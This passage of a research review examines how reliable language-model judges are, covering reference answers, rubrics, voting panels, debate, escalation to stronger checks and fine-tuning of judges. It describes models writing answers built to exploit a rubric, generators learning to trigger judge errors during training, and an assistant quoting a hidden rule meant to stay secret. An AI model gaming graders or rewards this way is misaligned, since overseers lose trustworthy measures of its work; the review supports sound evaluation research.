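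Newer judges still benefit from a reference answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), judges marked 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. With a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. Without one, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers, because it could not check statistics drawn from a collection of research data. A reference was not enough for Qwen3-8B, which still accepted 17% of the wrong answers and so made the systems it judged look 32.5% accurate when the true figure was about 20%.

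Claude's mistake was being too strict, but judges without a reference more often seem to be too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges in three languages gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human markers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the scores of 12 judges clustered near the top of the scale and varied between runs. Since judges can err either way, a team that cannot provide references for everything should follow Kranti and Vajjala's advice and test the judge on a sample with and without references.

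Having people check a model's answer costs less than having them write one. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues found that agreement was 0.61 when judges were given GPT-4o's verified answers as references, 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. A deliberately wrong reference cut agreement to 0.21, so skipping the check is risky. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

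### When the reference contradicts the judge

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a different one. Thirteen judges then marked two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed the reference it was given would mark the first wrong and the second right.

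On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement for the reference answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded by the correct answer would score zero. The judges often rejected answers that matched the replacement, and this is where they lost the most accuracy. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own earlier answer. This suggests that the judges could follow a reference but overrode it when it conflicted with their own answers.

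Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation that larger models do not escape, but their results are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Prompting was less effective. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on those questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

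Many of the random replacements were also absurd, such as a person with no connection to football as the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper. A judge that disregards such a reference may be helping the user. Plausible replacements are closer to the real risk, which arises when a correct reference contradicts a judge's outdated belief. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost up to 22 points and GPT-5 lost no more than 1.3.

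Judges can also follow a reference too readily. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a tool, such as the ID of a hire car. They put the correct value in a list of eight entries from an earlier step, then cut the text so that it showed the judge a wrong entry but not the right one. The chance that a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing, fell from 92–99.9% to 40–49% across the four judges tested.

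The two results are consistent if judges rely on a reference most when they have no belief of their own. A model may already be sure of a scientific fact but cannot know a car's ID in advance. In line with this, Lee and colleagues found larger losses when the replacement was a famous person and smaller ones when the question concerned fast-changing facts. If so, errors in a reference are most dangerous on unfamiliar material, where the judge also needs a reference most.

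Ma and colleagues propose having a separate model read the full record, without seeing the value under review, and write down what the value should be and where it comes from. With this reference, all four judges scored between 98.4 and 99.6% on the same test. Hiding the proposed value from the separate model matters. When the researchers instead searched the record for passages containing the proposed value, three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, because the search always found something that seemed to support them. The method requires an extra reading of the whole record, and a mistake by the separate model would probably carry over to the verdict.

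### When many answers are acceptable

A reference can make judging worse when good answers differ. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable. Showing the judge the article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as faults.

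For such tasks, the source itself is a better aid. On a set of claims with known labels, seeing the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their true positive and true negative rates) from about 57% to 78–80%. The weakest judge with the source beat the best one without it, though their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, a judge found 98% as many errors as with the full text.

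An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why the source matters. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that it could not give an estimate from the passages it had retrieved. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious reply until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot.

A reference can omit correct answers, even to a factual question. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A team can therefore usually trust a match and fact-check only the answers that do not match.

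### Solving the problem first

If no reference is available, the judge can write one by solving the problem before it sees the answers. This needs only one more response per question. It helped GPT-4 on MT-Bench's maths questions and, to a lesser extent, GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

Krumdick and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raised its agreement with the experts from 0.78 to 0.86 when that answer was right, but lowered agreement from 0.30 to 0.16 when the answer was wrong. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject the correct answer and favour a rival that makes the same mistake.

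Because the loss (0.14) is larger than the gain (0.08), GPT-4o would have to answer roughly 64% of questions correctly for the method to help overall, though kappa values do not average exactly. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so it had little to gain there. Qwen 2.5 7B would need the same accuracy but answered only 46% correctly, so solving first would probably make it a worse judge. Phi-4 gained 0.21 when it was right and lost nothing when it was wrong, because it was already judging no better than chance without a reference.

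When the judges marked single answers, using their own solutions as references had no consistent effect. They also remained more lenient towards wrong answers they had written themselves, as expected if the reference contains the same mistake. A team could reduce the risk of using a wrong reference by having the judge solve each problem several times and using its solution only when the attempts agree, but a model can make the same mistake each time.

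### Checking one criterion at a time

A rubric replaces a general question about quality with specific ones, such as whether the answer names the patients for whom a drug is unsafe. This makes rubrics well suited to catching omissions, because the judge no longer has to work out for itself what is missing.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how well judges check such criteria. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with one criterion and a human label. The research reports average about 7,000 tokens, and the records of coding agents at work about 49,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balanced accuracy on research, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the best on coding, at 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as a single trained person.

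Small error rates add up over a rubric. If a judge is right on 94.7% of criteria and its mistakes are independent, it will grade every criterion in a ten-item rubric correctly for about 58% of answers. At 89.4%, that falls to 33%. Some of these mistakes cancel out in a total score, but a single mistake on a criterion about a dose or a final result is enough for a wrong answer to pass.

Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes. Judges sometimes added requirements that the rubric did not contain, or gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In one example, an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. It refused to share a key but quoted the rule as its reason. The judge still marked the criterion about not revealing the instructions as met, because the assistant had kept the key secret. Plausible wrong answers could easily benefit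 from this leniency.

Checking four or five criteria in one call saves money, but it made every judge tested less accurate on the coding records, often by more than 10 points. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed. The effect of prompt wording also depended on the judge. Requiring criteria to be explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a team needs to test the prompt on the judge it will use.

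### Wrong answers that satisfy the rubric

Even a perfect check is useless if the criterion is wrong. Writing rubrics by hand is expensive, so developers often have a model generate them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested such rubrics on tasks where the evidence could not support the requested conclusion and an honest answer had to admit it. The test had four steps:

1. A model wrote a rubric from the question and the evidence.
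2. Claude Opus 5 read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checked the designed answer against a list of claims that the evidence did and did not allow.

The rubric failed if the designed answer made an unsupported claim and still scored at least as high as the honest one. One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

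Across 150 tasks, rubrics by Claude Opus 5 failed 8% of the time and those by GPT-5.4-mini 26%, with nine other models in between. On 45 especially hard tasks, an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The samples are small, and only the change for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Rubrics based on the list of allowed claims never failed on these 45 tasks, partly because the same list determined what counted as a failure.

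These rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8 to 26% range could therefore be much too low, unless the other two checkers were too strict. The writer in this test can also read the rubric and tries to exploit it. This resembles training on a rubric more than everyday use, where the writer usually has not seen the criteria.

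Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of the tasks some rubrics failed while others did not. A team could score each answer with several rubrics and have someone review any large disagreement, though a writer that could see all the rubrics might learn to satisfy them all at once.

### Repeated votes and panels

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes errors that vary from run to run. On RuVerBench, most of the benefit came within three to five votes, which take three to five times as much compute as a single verdict. More votes cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

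A panel of different models can correct some of those mistakes if the models do not share them. The table shows how often a majority would accept a wrong answer under three assumptions. In the middle column, 10% of wrong answers fool every judge, and the judges' other mistakes are independent.

| Judges | Each accepts 20%, independently | Each accepts 20%, half of it shared | Each accepts 75%, independently |
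|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 84% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% | 90% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Adding judges cannot remove the errors they share. If each judge accepts most wrong answers, as in the last column, a majority vote accepts even more of them than a single judge does.

Jain and colleagues tested 14 LLM judges of programming feedback, most of which rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of it. A minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges do, raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. If each judge had independently rejected 25% of the invalid feedback, the veto would have caught about 48% of it, which means many judges were clearly missing the same errors.

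Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught far more of the invalid feedback than the whole panel with a veto, but it also rejected more of the valid feedback (16.2%, compared with 4.5%). Which is better depends on how serious each mistake is. The veto threshold also has to come from labelled data, because four votes out of 14 may work poorly for another task.

Newer panels have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the middle verdict of three LLM judges never beat the most accurate single judge in the comparison and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. This somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers chose it using the same test items. The shared errors are stronger evidence. On 92 health items that one decision model had got wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

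Peng and colleagues measured how often strong judges make the same errors, though they did not test mixed panels. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding, which they call surprisingly low. But these judges make few errors, so independent errors would rarely coincide. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% on research and 7% on coding. The observed figures are about three or four times as high, although in some of these shared errors the label may be wrong rather than the judges. A mixed panel should still help here, but less than one might expect from the low percentages.

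### Debate and critics

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and the judge decides between them. The method assumes that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. Early evidence was fairly good. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about a text that the judge could not read. Model judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate. Part of this gain must come from what the debaters revealed about the text.

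Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with other methods in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to defend the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the debaters had no such advantage. The second case is closer to ordinary judging, where the judge can usually read everything the debaters can.

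Judges accept more wrong answers when they hear only the case for them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges that handle both images and text marked answers with and without an explanation. A plausible explanation reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected by about 13 percentage points on average, whether or not its writer was trying to persuade. Judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once an explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. However, two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

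An opponent does not always undo this effect. The 2026 paper *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* studied people who judged debates about short mystery stories. Participants wrote 196 explanations of their verdicts in debates where one side used an argument that exploited a cognitive bias, and 62% of these participants sided with that debater. This is an error rate only if that debater always defended the wrong answer. The explanations were also optional, so they may not represent all the verdicts. LLM judges may react differently to such arguments.

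Physical evidence helped participants in one story but not in another. In a story about a diamond necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence reached the right verdict, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the rest (12 of 19, compared with 31 of 41).

An opposing critic therefore seems most useful when it points to something the judge can check, such as a line in a proof or a passage in a source. If it only argues, the judge may side with the better writer, who may be defending the wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues found that requiring a judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint modestly reduced false complaints, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

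Critics can also do harm when nobody is defending a wrong answer. In the same study, when a model revised its work after criticism from a judge that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without any criticism, the share rose to 87%. A team should therefore test a critic on correct answers too. If a critic raises a judge's true negative rate from 60% to 80% but lowers its true positive rate from 95% to 70%, the judge catches more errors, but the average of the two rates falls from 77.5% to 75%.

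### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger check

The strongest check available, such as an expert or a full run of a program, is usually too expensive to use on every answer. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when a cheap check is enough. Suppose the judge gives each answer a score w that equals its chance of being correct. Let the strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong answer cost a, and rejecting a correct one cost b. The expected costs are then:

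- accept without checking: a(1 − w)
- reject without checking: bw
- use the strong check: 1

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss gives two thresholds. If a is 20 and b is 5, the system should accept answers that score above 0.95, reject those below 0.20 and check everything in between. How much checking this avoids depends on how often the judge gives scores near 0 or 1. If the judge gives every answer the same score, the system can't use the scores to choose which answers to check.

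Judges' raw scores often do not match the chance of being correct. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the threshold at which a judge accepted 80% of correct values was 0.631 for one model and 0.002 for another. Kiyani and colleagues therefore adjust the thresholds as the system runs. Besides the doubtful answers, the system sends a small random share of the confident verdicts to the strong check, since otherwise nobody would discover that the judge was confidently wrong. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold t changes as follows:

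- if the answer scored above t, raise t by η(1 − α)/q
- if it scored t or below, lower t by ηα/q

Here α is the share of wrong answers the team is willing to accept unchecked, η sets the size of each step, and q is the chance that the system would have checked that answer. Dividing by q gives rarely checked answers more weight, so that they also stand in for similar answers that went unchecked. The lower threshold works the same way for correct answers. Over time, the share of wrong answers accepted unchecked settles near α even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge sends far more answers to the strong check.

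On small Sudoku puzzles, a model solved 44.2% with a strong check on every step and 33.6% with only a weak check. A system combining the two solved 43.1% and used the strong check 46% less often. The reduction was smaller on the hardest maths problems because the weak check's scores were less decisive. There, strong checks per problem fell from 2.8 to 2, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

The guarantee applies only to the average, which is a serious weakness against convincing rival answers. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong answers, 100 of them very convincing, and α is 10%. The system can meet its target by catching all 900 obvious errors and accepting all 100 convincing ones. Separate thresholds for each generator or subject would help, as would more random checks on the answers with the highest scores. The strong check also has to differ from the judge in the errors it makes, not just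 in price, because sending an answer on doesn't help if both models accept the same falsehood.

### Matching the defence to the failure

A team can use its own test results to decide which defence to try first. If the judge fails mainly on questions it cannot answer, verified references should help a great deal, but more votes will help little. The table pairs each common failure with the defence most likely to reduce it.

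| What goes wrong | Defence to try | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot solve the problem | A reference answer that a person has verified | Errors that the reference shares, if the judge follows it |
| The judge cannot see the source or the earlier steps | The relevant part of the source, or a reference written without seeing the answer | Errors that depend on the parts left out |
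| The judge could solve the problem but is misled by the answer | Solving the problem first | Rivals that make the same mistake as the judge's solution |
| The judge overlooks a missing condition | A rubric that names the condition, with one criterion per call | Faults that the rubric does not mention or wrongly rewards |
| The verdict changes from run to run | Three to five votes by the same judge | Mistakes that the judge makes every time |
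| One judge has its own blind spots | A panel whose members make different errors, with a veto if they are all lenient | Errors that most of the panel share |
| A one-sided argument wins the judge over | A critic that must cite evidence the judge can check | Wrong answers with better advocates |
| The judge is often unsure | A stronger check for doubtful answers and a random sample of confident ones | Convincing errors that receive high scores |

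## Training judges on harder wrong answers

A team that runs an open model as its judge can also fine-tune it by training it further on pairs of answers with a known verdict. How much this helps depends largely on which wrong answers the pairs contain.

### Three ways to fine-tune a judge

In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model judges each pair of answers several times and explains its reasoning. The researchers keep the judgments with the right verdict and train the judge to reproduce them.

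Preference optimisation also uses the judgments the teacher got wrong. Each training example pairs a judgment that reaches the right verdict with one that reaches the wrong verdict, and training raises the judge's probability of writing the right one relative to the wrong one. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Reinforcement learning trains a judge without a teacher. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair of answers and earns one point for each right verdict and none for a wrong one. Training then makes the judgments that score above the group's average more likely. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant method but points out that the reward depends only on the verdict. A judgment that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason earns as much as a sound one, even if the training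 data include a written explanation of why one answer is better. The judge also learns nothing from a pair if all of its judgments are wrong, because none of them scores above the average.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared training methods on a judge with 4 billion parameters. Before training, the judge chose the better of two stories in 60.0% of pairs. Imitating its own successful judgments brought it to 60.7%, imitating a larger model's judgments to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning to 83.2%. A larger model trained on Reddit votes determined which story counted as better, so these figures measure how well a judge can learn another model's preferences, not how well it can find errors.

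The researchers also doubled the reward for right verdicts when the judge was usually right in both answer orders, but this bonus had almost no effect. The algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, so doubling every reward in the group changes nothing. A team that wants to reward consistency has to check that this division doesn't cancel the bonus.

### Learning from answers to a different question

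Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that a judge can improve without any human verdicts. From real users' chats, they chose 20,582 requests that called for reasoning. The model Mixtral answered each request, then wrote a similar request that asked for something different and answered that one well. They used this second answer as the rival for the original request, much like LLMBar's rivals that answer a neighbouring instruction.

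For each pair, the researchers sampled 15 judgments and kept one with the right verdict, if there was one. They trained Llama-3-70B to imitate these judgments, used the improved judge to write new judgments, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on those. Five rounds raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%. Mixtral wrote the judgments for the first round, which accounted for 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained.

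The gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on the Chat Hard category. Most pairs in that category come from LLMBar, so many of the rival answers in the test resembled those used in training. On reasoning, accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although every training request called for reasoning. Agreement with human voters on MT-Bench hardly changed (77.8% before and 78.9% after). The judge seems to have learned mainly to notice when an answer does not address the request, which is useful but does little to help it find subtle mistakes in answers that do.

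The filter also limited what the judge could learn, because the researchers discarded any pair for which all 15 judgments were wrong. This removed some bad labels, but also the rival answers that fooled the judge every time.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) places this work among judges that learn partly from their own output. In Meta-Rewarding, a related method, the model also compares its own judgments and learns from the comparison. Later judges have mostly moved beyond imitation. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists SFR-Judge, trained with DPO on 680,000 pairs, and JudgeLRM and J1, trained with reinforcement learning. JudgeLRM's developers found that imitation helped less in subjects where judging took more reasoning.

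### Rewritten rivals and a one-point gain

Lai and colleagues tested whether the rewritten wrong answers that BiasScope produces are useful for training. Their teacher model rewrote the worse answers in UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, to appeal to the biases they had found. They trained two models with DPO, each once on the original pairs and once on the pairs with rewritten answers. The table gives the models' error rates as judges on RewardBench.

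| Judge | Training data | Overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 14.3% | 35.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary pairs | 20.6% | 44.2% | 16.1% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Rewritten rivals | 13.3% | 35.5% | 5.1% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | None | 21.5% | 46.0% | 22.2% | 13.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Ordinary pairs | 23.2% | 49.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% |
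| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Rewritten rivals | 20.3% | 48.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% |

Compared with no extra training, training on rewritten rivals cut errors by only 1.0 points for Mistral and 1.2 for LLaMA, or roughly 30 to 35 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. Compared with training on ordinary pairs, it cut errors by 7.3 and 2.9 points, but mostly because the ordinary pairs made the judges worse.

The small overall change also combines larger changes in opposite directions. Mistral's error rate on reasoning fell by more than half, while its error rate on safety rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. That trade-off might be acceptable for marking maths solutions, but not for screening answers for harm.

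Even the one-point gain may not carry over to other tests, because BiasScope found the biases by studying the judges' mistakes on RewardBench, and Lai and colleagues then measured the improvement on the same benchmark. The training also appears to have taught the models which answers to write, not how to judge a pair, so training on judgments might give a better result.

### When style always marks the wrong answer

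Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, tried to train a judge to resist the biases it measures. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers to existing questions, each with a subtle error and a prominent surface feature, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. GPT-4o then checked whether the good answer was still better and rejected 11.9% of the new examples. The researchers first trained the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate 100 of GPT-4o's judgments for each type of bias, then used reinforcement learning on the full set.

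In the table, "reversed" is again the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when a bias was added. The middle row shows results from the same training without the biased examples.

| Training | Reversed | Accuracy on plain pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary examples only | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| With biased examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

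The biased examples nearly halved the reversals but also seem to have reduced general ability somewhat. The drop of 3.7 points on JudgeBench is only 13 pairs and could be chance, but scores on three other benchmarks also fell slightly. Adding more biased examples did not help. When the mix went from one biased example for every four ordinary ones to equal numbers, the share of right verdicts that reversed rose from 10.8% to 11.9%, and agreement with the labels on RMB, a general benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

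The judge's accuracy suggests that it learned to hold irrelevant features against an answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues conclude that it learned to discount them. A judge that ignored style would score about the same on plain and biased pairs, but this one scored 5 points higher on the biased pairs, where the worse answer had the attractive feature. In its training examples, the features that GPT-4o added were always in wrong answers, so the judge could choose correctly by distrusting them. The share of reversed verdicts doesn't measure this effect, because it counts only right verdicts that become wrong.

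A judge trained on wrong answers that are confident or well laid out may reject correct answers with the same features, just as some newer reward models have learned to penalize long answers. A team can reduce this risk by adding each feature to as many correct answers as wrong ones, so that the judge can't use it to predict which answer is better. The team should then test the judge on plain and elaborate versions of both correct and wrong answers, as RM-Bench does.

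### Judges age as generators improve

Strong models' errors are harder to catch, so a judge trained on older models' wrong answers may struggle with those of newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with two groups of open models. The weak group, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, got 17 to 26% of attempts right on DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style maths problems. The strong group, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, got 42 to 50% right.

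Each training or test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same generator. Both groups' pairs covered the same questions, so harder questions in one group could not explain a difference in scores. The researchers kept each judge's own answers out of its training data. They trained three judges on about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other, with GPT-4o as the teacher, then tested them on new questions. The scores are strict accuracy, which counts a judgment as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both answer orders.

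They define two measures, where Acc is accuracy on answers from the group named in the subscript and J is a judge trained on answers from the group in its own subscript:

future-proofing = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

refresh advantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

Future-proofing is the change in score when a judge trained on weak generators' answers is tested on strong generators' answers. The refresh advantage is the gain in score on the strong generators' answers from training the judge on those answers instead. The table gives both in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

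| Judge | Training method | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | Imitation | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-24B | Imitation | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 |

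Every judge did worse on answers from the stronger generators. The average loss was about 3.5 points with or without fine-tuning, and without it the same three models lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points. Future-proofing therefore mostly measures how much harder the new errors are. Singh and colleagues take the losses as evidence that training on old answers does not generalise, but a loss does not prove that a judge's training data are outdated.

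The refresh advantage is better evidence because both judges evaluate the same answers. It was positive in all nine cases, though it was at most 2 points with imitation alone. Combining imitation with DPO produced the most accurate judge for all three models. With both methods, Mistral-24B reached 71.1% accuracy on the strong generators' answers, compared with 47.7% with imitation alone and 38.0% without training.

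Retraining also did little harm to performance on older answers. On the weak generators' answers, the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those answers, so one judge can usually grade both older and newer answers. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions, where judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger generators' answers and retraining gave an advantage of up to 4.4 points. All of these generators are now old, and judges could lose more points on answers from today's models.

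### Updating the old judge or starting again

A team can also train its current judge a little further on new answers, which takes less training than starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO and concluded that it strikes a good balance between old and new generators, but their published scores on the strong generators' answers are less encouraging.

| Judge | Trained on weak answers | Then updated on strong answers | Trained afresh on strong answers |
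|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Updating recovered about half of the available gain for Llama and almost none for Ministral and Mistral. The future-proofing scores still improved for all three judges. For Ministral and Mistral, this was because the update lowered accuracy on the weak generators' answers, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The comparison is somewhat unfair to updating, since the updated judges made one pass through the new data and the fresh judges made three. A longer update might have done better.

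*J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that updates its judge in every round to suit the latest version of the generator. The judge's average score on RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the gains concentrated in the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Repeated updating therefore does not necessarily make a judge less accurate, but this result does not show whether a fresh judge would have done better.

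A judge's accuracy can drop more on new questions than on answers from new generators. Singh and colleagues also tested their judges on new answers to questions from the training set. With both training methods and strong generators, Mistral-24B scored 81.3% on these familiar questions and 71.1% on unfamiliar ones. The untrained model scored about 38% on both sets, so the unfamiliar questions were no harder. The judge had probably learned the answers to many training questions and could use them much like reference answers. A test that reuses training questions will therefore overstate the judge's accuracy on new questions, even if every answer in the test is new.

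### A retraining routine

Fine-tuning makes most sense for a team that needs a small, cheap judge. Even after training, Zhou and colleagues' judge was right on only about half of JudgeBench, which the best current models have nearly solved. A team that does need its own judge can use the following routine whenever its generator changes:

1. Pair the new generator's own right and wrong answers to the same questions, as JudgeBench did.
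2. Set aside whole questions for testing, not just some of the pairs, so that the judge cannot benefit from remembering an answer.
3. Add some wrong answers with attractive rewriting, starting with about one for every four ordinary pairs. Give the same features to equally many correct answers, and have a person check a sample of the labels.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs, using imitation followed by DPO or reinforcement learning. If that is too expensive, update the current judge, but do not assume that the result will be as good.
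5. Compare the new judge with the old one on the held-out questions, using answers from both the new generator and the old one. Report each subject separately, since a gain in reasoning can come with a loss in safety.
6. Replace the old judge only if the gain on the new generator's answers is larger than chance and the losses elsewhere are acceptable.

The fifth step gives the team its own estimate of the refresh advantage. If the estimate is close to zero, the new errors may be too hard for a judge of that size to detect, and a larger judge or verified references will probably help more than further training.

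### Random errors and errors a generator can learn

This routine assumes that the generator improves independently of the judge, which is no longer true when a developer trains the generator on the judge's scores. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the generator can find the error and reproduce it.

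A judge's random errors mostly slow the generator's learning. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, with no pattern in its mistakes. If each accepted answer earns one point, correct answers average 0.9 points and wrong ones 0.3. Training compares answers with one another, so only the difference of 0.6 matters. This difference is Youden's J, which also appears in the formula for correcting a judge's scores. As long as J is above zero, the generator still improves, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

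Generators can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model's accuracy on a maths benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But another model's training collapsed with only 30% reversed, and slower learning can lead to a worse final model if the training budget is fixed.

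Errors that a generator can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Suppose a judge has a true negative rate of 99% on a generator's wrong answers, and the 1% it accepts all share a feature that it mistakes for quality. Every wrong answer with that feature earns a full reward, so the generator learns to produce more of them. Once half of its wrong answers have the feature, the true negative rate has fallen to 50%, even though the judge has not changed.

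In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, errors of this kind made real performance stall or collapse, sometimes even when the errors were rare at first. The outcome depends on whether the generator produces the feature often enough to be rewarded for it, and on how reliably the judge accepts answers that have it. A more capable generator may therefore exploit a weakness that a less capable one never finds.

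Some systematic errors do less damage because the generator cannot exploit them across questions. For example, a wrong answer key rewards a mistake on only one question. Such errors tend to lower accuracy gradually or by a limited amount.

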